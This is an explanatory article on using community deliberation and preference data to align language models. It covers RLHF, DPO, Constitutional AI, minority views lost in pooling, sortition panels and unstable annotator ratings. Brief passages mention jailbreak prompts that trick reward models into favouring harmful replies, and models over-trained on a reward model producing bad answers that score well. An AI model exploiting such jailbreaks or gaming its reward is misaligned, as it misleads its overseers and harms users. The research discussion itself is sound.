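# Community Deliberation as a Source of Preference Data for Aligning Language Models

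## What is deliberated preference data?

Deliberated preference data are records of what people want from a language model's answers after they have discussed the matter with others. A language model is the text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After its initial training, developers adjust it so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of the human judgment used for this comes from individuals working alone, who read two answers and pick one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) points out that developers often then pool these judgments into a single preferred response or score, even though the people who gave them disagree. In deliberative methods, a group discusses, in speech or writing, how a model should answer, and developers use the group's conclusions to train or instruct the model.

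*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, for example, showed a short dialogue to Southeast Asian participants in the United States. A user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks a chatbot what a computer science PhD at Berkeley costs and whether a scholarship is available. The chatbot replies that the user would probably qualify. When the user mentions a bachelor's degree and five years of work as a software engineer, the chatbot reverses its answer, saying that someone with five years in industry is no longer "underprivileged". Each participant first read the dialogue alone, rated the appropriateness of the chatbot's conduct on a seven-point scale and wrote down a reason. Six participants then discussed the dialogue by video with a moderator, and at the end each gave a new rating that the others could not see.

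One participant in these sessions wanted the chatbot to admit that it could not judge the user's situation and to name somebody who could. Another worried that the reply might discourage someone from pursuing higher education at all. The article's main text does not compare the earlier ratings with the later ones, so the case illustrates the procedure but not its effect. It does show that one conversation can produce several kinds of data: two ratings per person, the reasons for them, a sketch of a better reply, and complaints that a researcher could rewrite as rules. What a developer can do with each depends on how training works.

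### How preference data shapes a model

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in raw text. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completed the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped. This further training, called post-training, shapes how a model answers people.

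Preference data matter most where no single answer is correct. People find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so the usual task is a pairwise comparison, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The winner may still be poor, since it only has to beat the other answer. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points. But Lambert notes that an early project with an eight-point scale reduced each rating to a binary label before training. With binary labels, a discussion that weakens a person's preference without reversing it leaves the label the same, so training doesn't reflect the change.

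Developers next turn many such choices into a scoring rule. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the score r. The standard version relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a person will pick A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices, and the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, and the formula does not include who made the choice.

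In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so training the language model too hard on its scores can produce bad answers that score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, weighted by a constant β, that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point.

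Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turning this equation round expresses the score in terms of the two models' probabilities:

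r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the trained model and π_ref the starting model. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the last term. The remaining terms go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons. In practice, DPO widens the gap in probability between the chosen and the rejected answer. In its basic form, it gives every pair equal weight, regardless of how strongly the annotator felt.

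Preference data can also come from a model applying a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained a model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They began with a model that was helpful but would also help with harmful requests. They gave it such a request, told it to criticise its own reply using a principle, and then had it rewrite the reply. They repeated this with principles picked at random and trained a model on the final versions. Next, they generated two answers to each harmful prompt and had a model choose the one that better fitted a principle. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, mixed with human comparisons about helpfulness, and then used it for reinforcement learning as usual.

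Ordinary RLHF uses tens of thousands of human labels, whereas Bai and colleagues used a constitution of about ten principles. Each principle therefore influences training far more than any single comparison does, so it matters who writes them. Bai and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Much of the work on deliberation follows that suggestion.

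### Who takes part, how they exchange views, and what comes out

Deliberation is an exchange of reasons in a group, after which members may revise their views. Studies use the word for quite different activities, so it helps to compare who takes part, how they exchange reasons and what they produce.

Participants may all belong to one community, meaning people linked by identity, place, culture or shared activity, or they may form a cross-section of a population. Bergman and colleagues held only enclave sessions, in which all participants shared one identity. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead recruited about a thousand people to match US adults in age, gender, income and geography. A cross-section supports claims about what the public accepts, but a sample of a thousand will include only about thirty people from a community that makes up 3 per cent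 of the country. A dozen people from that community can explain in detail what troubles them about an answer, but they cannot show how common their view is among its other members.

Participants may deliberate live, where they can answer a reason as soon as they hear it, or in writing. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system in which people write down their opinions, a language model drafts a group statement, the members write critiques of the draft, and the model revises it. Members respond to the draft, not directly to one another. The most limited form of exchange is voting on each other's statements, as participants did in the study by Huang and colleagues using an online tool called Polis. They marked each statement "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and could add their own. Participants see one another's reasons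 only if someone puts them in a statement.

It is debatable whether such voting counts as deliberation. Huang and colleagues call Polis a platform for online deliberation. Bergman and colleagues use a stricter standard and concede that even their moderated discussions were not "fully deliberative", because nobody asked the participants to reach a consensus. Their sessions clearly qualify under the definition above. Polis qualifies only loosely, because voters can encounter new considerations but cannot question the person who raised them.

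Deliberation may produce revised ratings, a list of rules, a group statement that the members can jointly endorse, or the reasons people gave. Ratings seem closest to ordinary preference data, but turning a rating of one reply into a comparison requires a second reply to the same prompt, perhaps the better one that the group sketched. Cost is another reason to favour rules. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Bergman and colleagues paid each participant $150 for a session that covered six to nine dialogues, which for a group of six comes to between $100 and $150 per dialogue before the moderator's fee. Nobody is likely to collect tens of thousands of comparisons at that price, but a rule can guide a model's answers to prompts that the group never saw.

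*CALMA* (2025) makes a related distinction between methods that find out which values matter to people and methods that find out where people stand on values already under consideration. It places the studies by Bergman and colleagues and Huang and colleagues in the first group. It places Wikibench, in which a community curates test data through discussion, and PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people of varied backgrounds, in the second.

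Preference data is deliberated only if it comes from discussion among people, so collecting written reasons is not enough. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, described as the largest open preference dataset of its time, which includes annotators' written explanations of their choices. A developer can learn from these explanations why someone preferred an answer, but not whether that person would have kept the preference after hearing an objection. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" also involves no discussion among people. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a method in which a model reasons over a written policy before it answers.

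### Two meanings of "minority"

Deliberation researchers use "minority" for both minority opinions and marginalised groups, often without saying which they mean. A minority opinion is a view held by fewer people than the opposing view in a given group or population. A marginalised group is a social group with a history of exclusion.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), for instance, describes the Habermas Machine as seeking broad agreement while "incorporating critical minority viewpoints". The minority here is whoever disagrees with most of the group. Bergman and colleagues, however, use the term minority groups for communities with a history of marginalisation in the United States. One of their four communities was women, who are not a numerical minority. Members of the same community can also disagree with each other. A participant in the Southeast Asian sessions who found the scholarship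 answer acceptable might well have held a minority opinion within the session, while belonging to the same marginalised group as everyone else in it.

A method can therefore protect people who share a minority opinion without protecting a minority community. Huang and colleagues sorted their participants into opinion groups by how they voted and favoured statements that had support in every group. This guards against a majority overriding a large bloc of dissenters. But suppose two opinion groups have 500 members each, and forty people from one community are split evenly between them. If all forty reject a rule that everyone else accepts, each group still shows 96 per cent agreement, and the rule looks like a consensus. Huang and colleagues could not have checked whether this happened to a racial group, because the survey company that recruited their participants did not track race.

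### Where the idea comes from

The methods draw on two older traditions. One is democratic theory, in which Huang and colleagues distinguish two schools. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, and RLHF, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula, is closely related to it. Deliberative theory arose in reaction to this mechanical approach and holds that people should weigh arguments together before voting. Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies put it into practice. The political theorist Jürgen Habermas, for whom the Habermas Machine is named, stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Polis tries to combine the two schools by taking open contributions from participants and ending with a formal count.

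The other tradition is participatory design, in which the people affected by a technology help design it through focus groups, interviews, workshops and citizens' juries. Practitioners applied it to algorithms before chatbots were common. Bergman and colleagues cite a 2019 project in which people collectively developed algorithmic policies for their own communities. They also repeat a warning from this tradition that participation can be extractive, as when a company gathers a community's knowledge to improve a product that mainly benefits the company.

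Applications to language models came in quick succession from late 2022. That November, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) described a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote consensus statements on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Participants wrote their opinions and rated draft statements. A reward model learned from these ratings to predict each person's preferences, which let the system rank new drafts by their appeal to the whole group. Participants preferred its statements to those of models working from instructions alone more than 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent from the statement. This is early evidence that an individual's opinion can affect the final statement, though it does not show that an unpopular opinion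 does.

Bergman and colleagues held their discussions between December 2022 and March 2023. That March, a forum on deliberation and alignment began meeting every two weeks, with participants from several of these projects. In the resulting paper, *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, Turan and colleagues observed that large institutions already used such methods successfully but that their use for aligning AI was "remarkably nascent". Anthropic announced the work of Huang and colleagues in October 2023, and the full paper followed in 2024. The Habermas Machine appeared in October 2024, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025).

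These early projects had different aims. The 2022 system and the Habermas Machine learned from people's judgments how to write statements on behalf of a group, which is a different task from answering the public's questions. Bergman and colleagues produced a list of rules and left its use in training to later work. Only Huang and colleagues went on to train a general-purpose chatbot, and their participants had the least opportunity for discussion.

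## How does standard post-training lose minority views, and can individual ratings be repaired?

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Answer X offers secular comfort, such as that healing takes time, while answer Y speaks to the user's faith. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer X and 30 per cent prefer Y. A developer who trains on individual ratings can lose the view of the 30 per cent when recruiting raters, choosing which answers they see, pooling their choices into one score, or training the model towards that score.

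### Who rates

The people who hold a minority view may not be among the raters. Anthropic's public HH dataset from 2022 contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English. Only 115 people made them, too few to include more than a handful from any small community.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the consequence with an imagined chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company that runs it asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from wealthier families and prefer other content, so the chatbot is trained to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the information to see how they could afford college lose a great deal.

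In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how much the choice of raters matters in practice. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for 27,375 ratings in all. A model without safety filters wrote the answers and was sometimes told, for example, to reply as someone who believes in patriarchy.

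Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from odds ratios (0.82 and 1.44). If a woman has a 50 per cent chance of giving at least a certain toxicity rating, a comparable man has about a 45 per cent chance. If a White participant has a 50 per cent chance of giving at least a certain emotional awareness rating, a comparable Black participant has about a 59 per cent chance. The groups' ratings tend to differ but overlap heavily. Raters within each group also disagreed. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

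Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, starting from seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. These effects are small but statistically significant, which shows that a model's behavior depends on which group's ratings it is trained on. The results don't show that a group would like the model trained on its ratings, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. Black participants, for example, may judge emotional awareness by a different standard.

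### Which answers the raters see

A rater can only choose among the answers shown. Someone who wants a mamey (a tropical fruit) but has to pick between an apple and a banana leaves no record of what they wanted. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* uses this comparison to introduce a problem that most work on preference data had overlooked. The answers shown to raters usually come from language models, which tend to give similar answers.

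To measure this, the researchers, most of them at Meta, compared people with models on the same prompts. The pollster YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers. One was a Llama model's standard answer. The researchers had curated the other three by hand to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. For most prompts, they used one of two scales that Inglehart and Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

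In all five countries, people's choices spread widely over both scales. The researchers then put the prompts to 21 leading models, 20 times each, and had a GPT-4o judge place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expression sides of the two scales. The models were somewhat less uniform in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

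The study's headline figure is that the models' answers in English match only 41 per cent of human preferences. This is the share of people whose scores on both scales were at least as high as the lowest model score, not the share of answers that people liked. It is a fairly generous measure, since it includes people who are more secular than any of the models.

Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling a model several times with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four sampled answers contained a traditional answer, and 30 per cent contained a survival answer. Changing the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not mean more varied values. If all four replies to the grieving user are secular, the 30 per cent who favour Y will choose whichever secular reply they mind least. Their votes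 then don't record their preference for Y, and reweighting the votes later cannot recover it.

The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. In practice, a single prompt is enough to produce this effect. When the researchers told one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

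They also tested whether this affects what a model can learn. They generated candidate answers to the prompts of the PRISM dataset in three ways: ordinary sampling from one model, ordinary sampling from 21 models, and negatively correlated sampling from one model. GPT-4o then acted as a rater who consistently favours one of the four values, which kept the preferences fixed while the candidate answers varied. The researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. With ordinary sampling, even from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the same models before fine-tuning only about as often as chance would predict. With negatively correlated sampling, they did so around 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

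The researchers used the same technique to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators, who came from the same five countries as the 15,000 survey participants but were a separate group. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn what one person wants across topics. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. HH and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt, so it is hard to tell whether two people's choices differ because they disagree or because they saw different prompts.

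Negatively correlated sampling still depends on which values a model produces when prompted for diverse ones, and the researchers tested it on two very broad scales. One participant in Bergman and colleagues' study asked for the chatbot to admit that it could not judge. That reply has no obvious place on either scale, and a model prompted for diverse values might never generate it.

### How training pools the ratings

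Suppose now that the developer gets both of these things right. The raters mirror the population, and all of them see X and Y. People are not perfectly consistent, so let each rater pick the answer they favour 90 per cent of the time. X then wins this share of the comparisons:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The Bradley-Terry formula converts that rate into a gap between the two answers' scores of ln(0.66/0.34), which is also about 0.66. A reward model trained only on the 70 per cent would score X higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, and one trained only on the 30 per cent would score Y higher by the same amount. The pooled gap represents a mild preference for X that none of the raters has. A population in which everyone leaned slightly towards X would produce the same gap, so a developer who sees only the pooled votes could not tell the two populations apart.

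Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs of answers drawn at random, a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count. The term comes from an 18th-century voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer from the set. A language model trained to maximize the reward is therefore trained towards the answer with the highest Borda count.

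This does little for minorities with strong preferences, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers and hardly anything about how much it matters to them. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the information causes each of 80 wealthier students one point of annoyance and is worth 20 points to each of 20 poorer students. Showing it does 320 points of net good but still loses by 80 votes to 20. In the grief example, if the 30 per cent became so firm that they always chose Y, the rate for X would fall only from 0.66 to 0.63.

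A better algorithm cannot fully solve this with the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited samples, because populations with very different stakes can produce identical votes. They also note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, so they don't conclude that intensity should always count. They show that the Borda ranking agrees with average benefit when individual differences act like random noise of the same kind on every answer. The problem is greatest when one group has a large stake in one particular answer, as with the grant.

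With more than two answers, the Borda count can depart from majority rule, sometimes to a minority's benefit. For example, a third reply could ask the grieving user what gives them comfort. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank the secular answer first, the question second and the religious answer last. The other 40 per cent rank the question first, the religious answer second and the secular answer last. The secular answer beats each rival by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 0.6. The question gets only 0.4 against the secular answer but beats the religious one unanimously, so it averages 0.7 and wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other head to head. The result helps the 40 per cent, but only if someone has included the compromise among the answers.

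### How hard training pushes

How much a score gap of 0.66 reduces Y's share of the answers depends on β, the weight of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the final odds of X against Y equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). With even starting odds and β at 1, the factor is 1.94, and the model gives X 66 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 760, and the model gives X 99.9 per cent of the time. A β of 0.1 is an ordinary setting, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses it for all its models.

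The table varies the example. In every row, the raters who favour X pick it 90 per cent of the time.

| Raters who favour Y | How often they pick Y | Y's share of answers before training | β | Y's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 50% | 1 | 34% |
| 30% | 90% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.13% |
| 30% | 100% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 1 | 5.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.1 | below 0.0001% |

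Training pulls a model towards these end points, but a real model may stop short of them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". If 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and training has no penalty, the best-scoring model gives that answer every time. This happens even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so collecting more or cleaner ratings does not prevent it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, add that when two answers are almost tied, a tiny shift in opinion flips the model from always giving one to always giving the other.

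The fourth row of the table shows a different bias. Here β is 1, which preserved the 66 to 34 split when the starting odds were even, but Y ends up with 5 per cent because the model seldom gave it at the start. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which keeps the model close to an unaligned starting point. The 21 models in the five-country study were so alike that unequal starting odds are probably normal. Stopping training early doesn't remove the bias, because the target is already skewed.

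### Repairs that keep the raters apart

Each of these losses has a proposed remedy in which raters don't talk to each other. The strongest argument for these remedies is cost. Ali and colleagues spent about $6,000 on participants to have 1,761 answers rated by an average of three people each, or roughly $3.40 per answer. In the study by Bergman and colleagues, each dialogue that a group discussed cost at least $100. Individual ratings can also cover many more topics and people, and a developer can re-weight an existing dataset.

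Sana and colleagues did this by choosing whose ratings to use. They borrowed sortition, the selection of a panel by lottery subject to quotas, which organisers of citizens' assemblies use to make a small group resemble the public. They started with PRISM, which had 57,750 usable comparisons by 1,394 people, and set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. An algorithm then set the odds of drawing each panel that met the quotas, so that the person least likely to be selected had as high a chance as possible. The largest feasible panel had 145 members.

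Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the "Hard Panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' 5,737 comparisons. For the "Soft Panel", they kept everyone's comparisons but weighted each person by their chance of selection, so that someone from a scarce group counted for more. In both versions, a person's total weight does not depend on how many comparisons they made. They prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the Hard Panel's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw.

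The evaluation compared the models against the 75 principles from the public process run by Huang and colleagues. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model tested, the Hard Panel version beat the one trained on all of PRISM in 61.8 per cent of rankings. The Soft Panel version won only 52.0 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval (50.6 to 53.4) excludes a tie. The Hard Panel version also beat a model trained on PRISM's own sample of 230 representative US raters, in 57.6 per cent of rankings. The order was the same for models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, with smaller gaps.

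It is unclear how much of this comes from representation. If the Hard and Soft Panels pursue the same objective on average, demographic balance alone can hardly explain why one wins so much more often than the other. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel for their main experiments, and it may have been a lucky draw. Repeated training on a small dataset also changes a model more, though the ranking held when they shortened the training to allow for this. Although the panel matched US quotas, only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

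Huang and colleagues selected principles with broad support, so a model can do well on them however it handles contested ones. Sortition also doesn't change how ratings are pooled or how training pushes the model towards the majority's answer. If only 10 per cent of the raters in the grief example favour Y, against 30 per cent of the public, a model trained with β at 0.1 gives Y about once in four million answers. A panel that matches the public exactly raises that to once in 760, so the minority still almost never gets its answer even with its fair share of the votes.

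Other repairs change how ratings are combined. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters by how much each lowered the toxicity of the trained models. Keeping every rating lowered it by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking the majority's rating by 0.158, using one rater's by 0.146, and keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed by 0.039. They summarise this as a 53 per cent advantage for preserving disagreement over majority voting. Some of that advantage may come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating yields more training pairs and requiring unanimity yields fewer. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping everything, even though it gives only one label per answer, as majority voting does. Unlike a majority vote, an average shifts when one person objects strongly.

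The rating scale and the training method also mattered in the same experiments. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198, so collapsing strength of feeling into two categories made the reduction smaller. DPO also did far better than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers against one another. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, toxicity fell by 0.159 with DPO and by 0.020 with GRPO. These results don't directly measure minority influence, because a model can become less toxic without preserving unpopular opinions.

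Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that makes disagreement visible by giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range signals hidden context. They tested the model on the HH dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Differences between answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent on the two combined. The method therefore detected the conflict without labels identifying it. The team also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts, and judging answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13 per cent.

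This kind of caution could help or hurt a minority. It penalizes answers that some people find awful, which protects those people. But it also penalizes any answer that divides people, as both X and Y do, so the grieving user might get a bland, inoffensive answer that nobody wanted.

Xiao and colleagues instead replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over different answers. At the optimum, the model gives each answer as often as the reward model's preferences imply, 66 to 34 in the example, whatever its starting probabilities. A version of this method brought the trained model closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did, by 29 per cent on Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent on the smaller OPT-1.3B. Kim and colleagues aim to give each answer a probability that reflects how many people favour it, without needing to know who belongs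 to which group. People who like an answer best will vote for it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't be larger than the answer's lowest vote share. Kim and colleagues use limits like this to work out which group sizes fit the data, then set the model's probabilities accordingly.

However, a minority may not want proportional answers. A model that always gives X suits 70 per cent of users. If it gives X and Y at random in proportions of 66 to 34, users get the answer they favour only 56 per cent of the time. Those who want Y now get it about a third of the time instead of never, but more grieving users overall get a reply they don't favour. Varying the answers makes more sense when one user sees several of them, or when the aim is to describe what a population thinks.

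Serving different answers to different people avoids this trade-off. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) starts from the fact that chatbots with user accounts already have some information about their users. The developer names a set of groups, which may overlap, and collects one comparison per person. The algorithm then learns a policy such that, within every group, no fixed mix of answers would be much preferred to what the policy provides. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix would have brought the worst-served group 8 per cent more benefit than the learned policy did. Under a leading method that treats everyone alike, the gap was 28 per cent.

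Coffee is an easy case for tailoring answers to each group, because nobody minds what a stranger drinks. With a contested request, people often disagree about what the chatbot should do for everybody, and tailoring doesn't settle that. The method also requires the developer to know which groups matter and who belongs to them. For the same guarantee, covering a community of 3 per cent takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as covering one of 30 per cent.

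### What a better count leaves out

All of these methods take the rating as given, but a rater may have no considered view to record. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the median participant took around ten minutes to read a consent form and five definitions, give 25 ratings and answer questions about themselves, which leaves less than 25 seconds per rating. Some of those ratings were surely firm judgments, but others may have been guesses that the same person would change on another day. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this inconsistency as a form of hidden context, so a wide range of scores in their method could come from two groups with firm opposing views or from one undecided group. Methods that preserve disagreement therefore preserve indecision as well.

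The developer also still decides what to ask. Ali and colleagues chose prompts about gender and defined all five qualities. Sana and colleagues chose seven attributes for their quotas, not including disability. Community Alignment gave annotators more control than most, letting them write some of the opening prompts and all of the later ones, but they still had to choose one of four answers written by a model. These methods also don't let raters hear one another. In the Pell Grant example, some of the wealthier students might well put up with a line about grants if they heard from a classmate who needed it.

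## What does discussion add to a person's rating?

The PRISM dataset contains a few exchanges that the same person rated more than once. In one of them, a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. One annotator rated this exchange 10 out of 100 the first time, 50 another time and 100 another. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses such cases to argue that many ratings do not record any preference. Discussion might help people form a preference before they rate.

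### Ratings without a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, their earlier answers did not predict their later ones well. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

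A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The person does react to the content, but different wording or a different mood can bring up different considerations. For instance, people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". In PRISM, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The chatbot had declined to take a side, which can look balanced or evasive. Unlike a non-attitude, from which a developer learns nothing, a constructed preference shows which considerations matter to the person, but the developer cannot count on the same verdict next time.

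Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a genuine view that had not yet settled. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, these shares don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also depends on the researchers' own reading of each case. A score of 10 for a friendly greeting could come from a careless click, and an attention check would address carelessness better than a discussion would. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass such checks.

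Their other dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be for a chatbot to help with various requests. It contains no repeated items, so the researchers looked for requests that meant the same thing in different words and found three pairs. In 16.7 per cent of cases, an annotator's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

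They then tested whether inconsistency affects the collective verdict. For each annotator, they compared the spread of scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread of the same person's scores across random requests. They treated a relatively wide spread within themes as inconsistency. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that gap, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13.19 points as the shift from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

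The paper also reports that filtering changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests, in simulations with panels of five. But an appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when the panels came only from the consistent half and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half, so some verdicts may have changed just because the pool was different. The measure also treats a wide spread of ratings within a theme as inconsistency, even when the rater firmly believes that some privacy requests, for example, are harmless and others dangerous. The results therefore show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the discarded ratings were uninformative.

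*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold the preferences they have just expressed. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of these choices, the next page showed the annotator the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Annotators did not report the switch in 91 per cent of the 200 trials. One annotator chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

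The experiment casts doubt on annotators' written reasons. If people can readily justify a choice they never made, an explanation written after a real choice is weak evidence of what led to it. This is a problem for the written explanations in the Community Alignment dataset. The result does not mean that 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong, because the switch came after the choice, and ordinary data collection would record the original choice. Some annotators may also have noticed the switch and kept quiet, or forgotten which answer they had picked, since they could no longer see both.

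Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10 per cent at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer would be unlikely to notice. The damage depended on which labels were reversed. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of labels where the two answers were closest, the smaller model ranked 40 per cent of test pairs differently from a model trained on clean data. Reversing the 30 per cent with the clearest winners changed the ranking of only 23 per cent of pairs. People's preferences are presumably weakest when two answers are close, so unstable ratings may do more harm than the same number of random errors.

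### What happens when annotators talk

Discussion could improve a rating if someone shares a fact that the others lack or points out a detail they missed. The group may also discover that its members understand the question differently, for example if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking them to rate again would not expose this difference, because each would be consistent with their own earlier ratings. People who have to defend a reason may also find that it doesn't support their answer, and change their mind.

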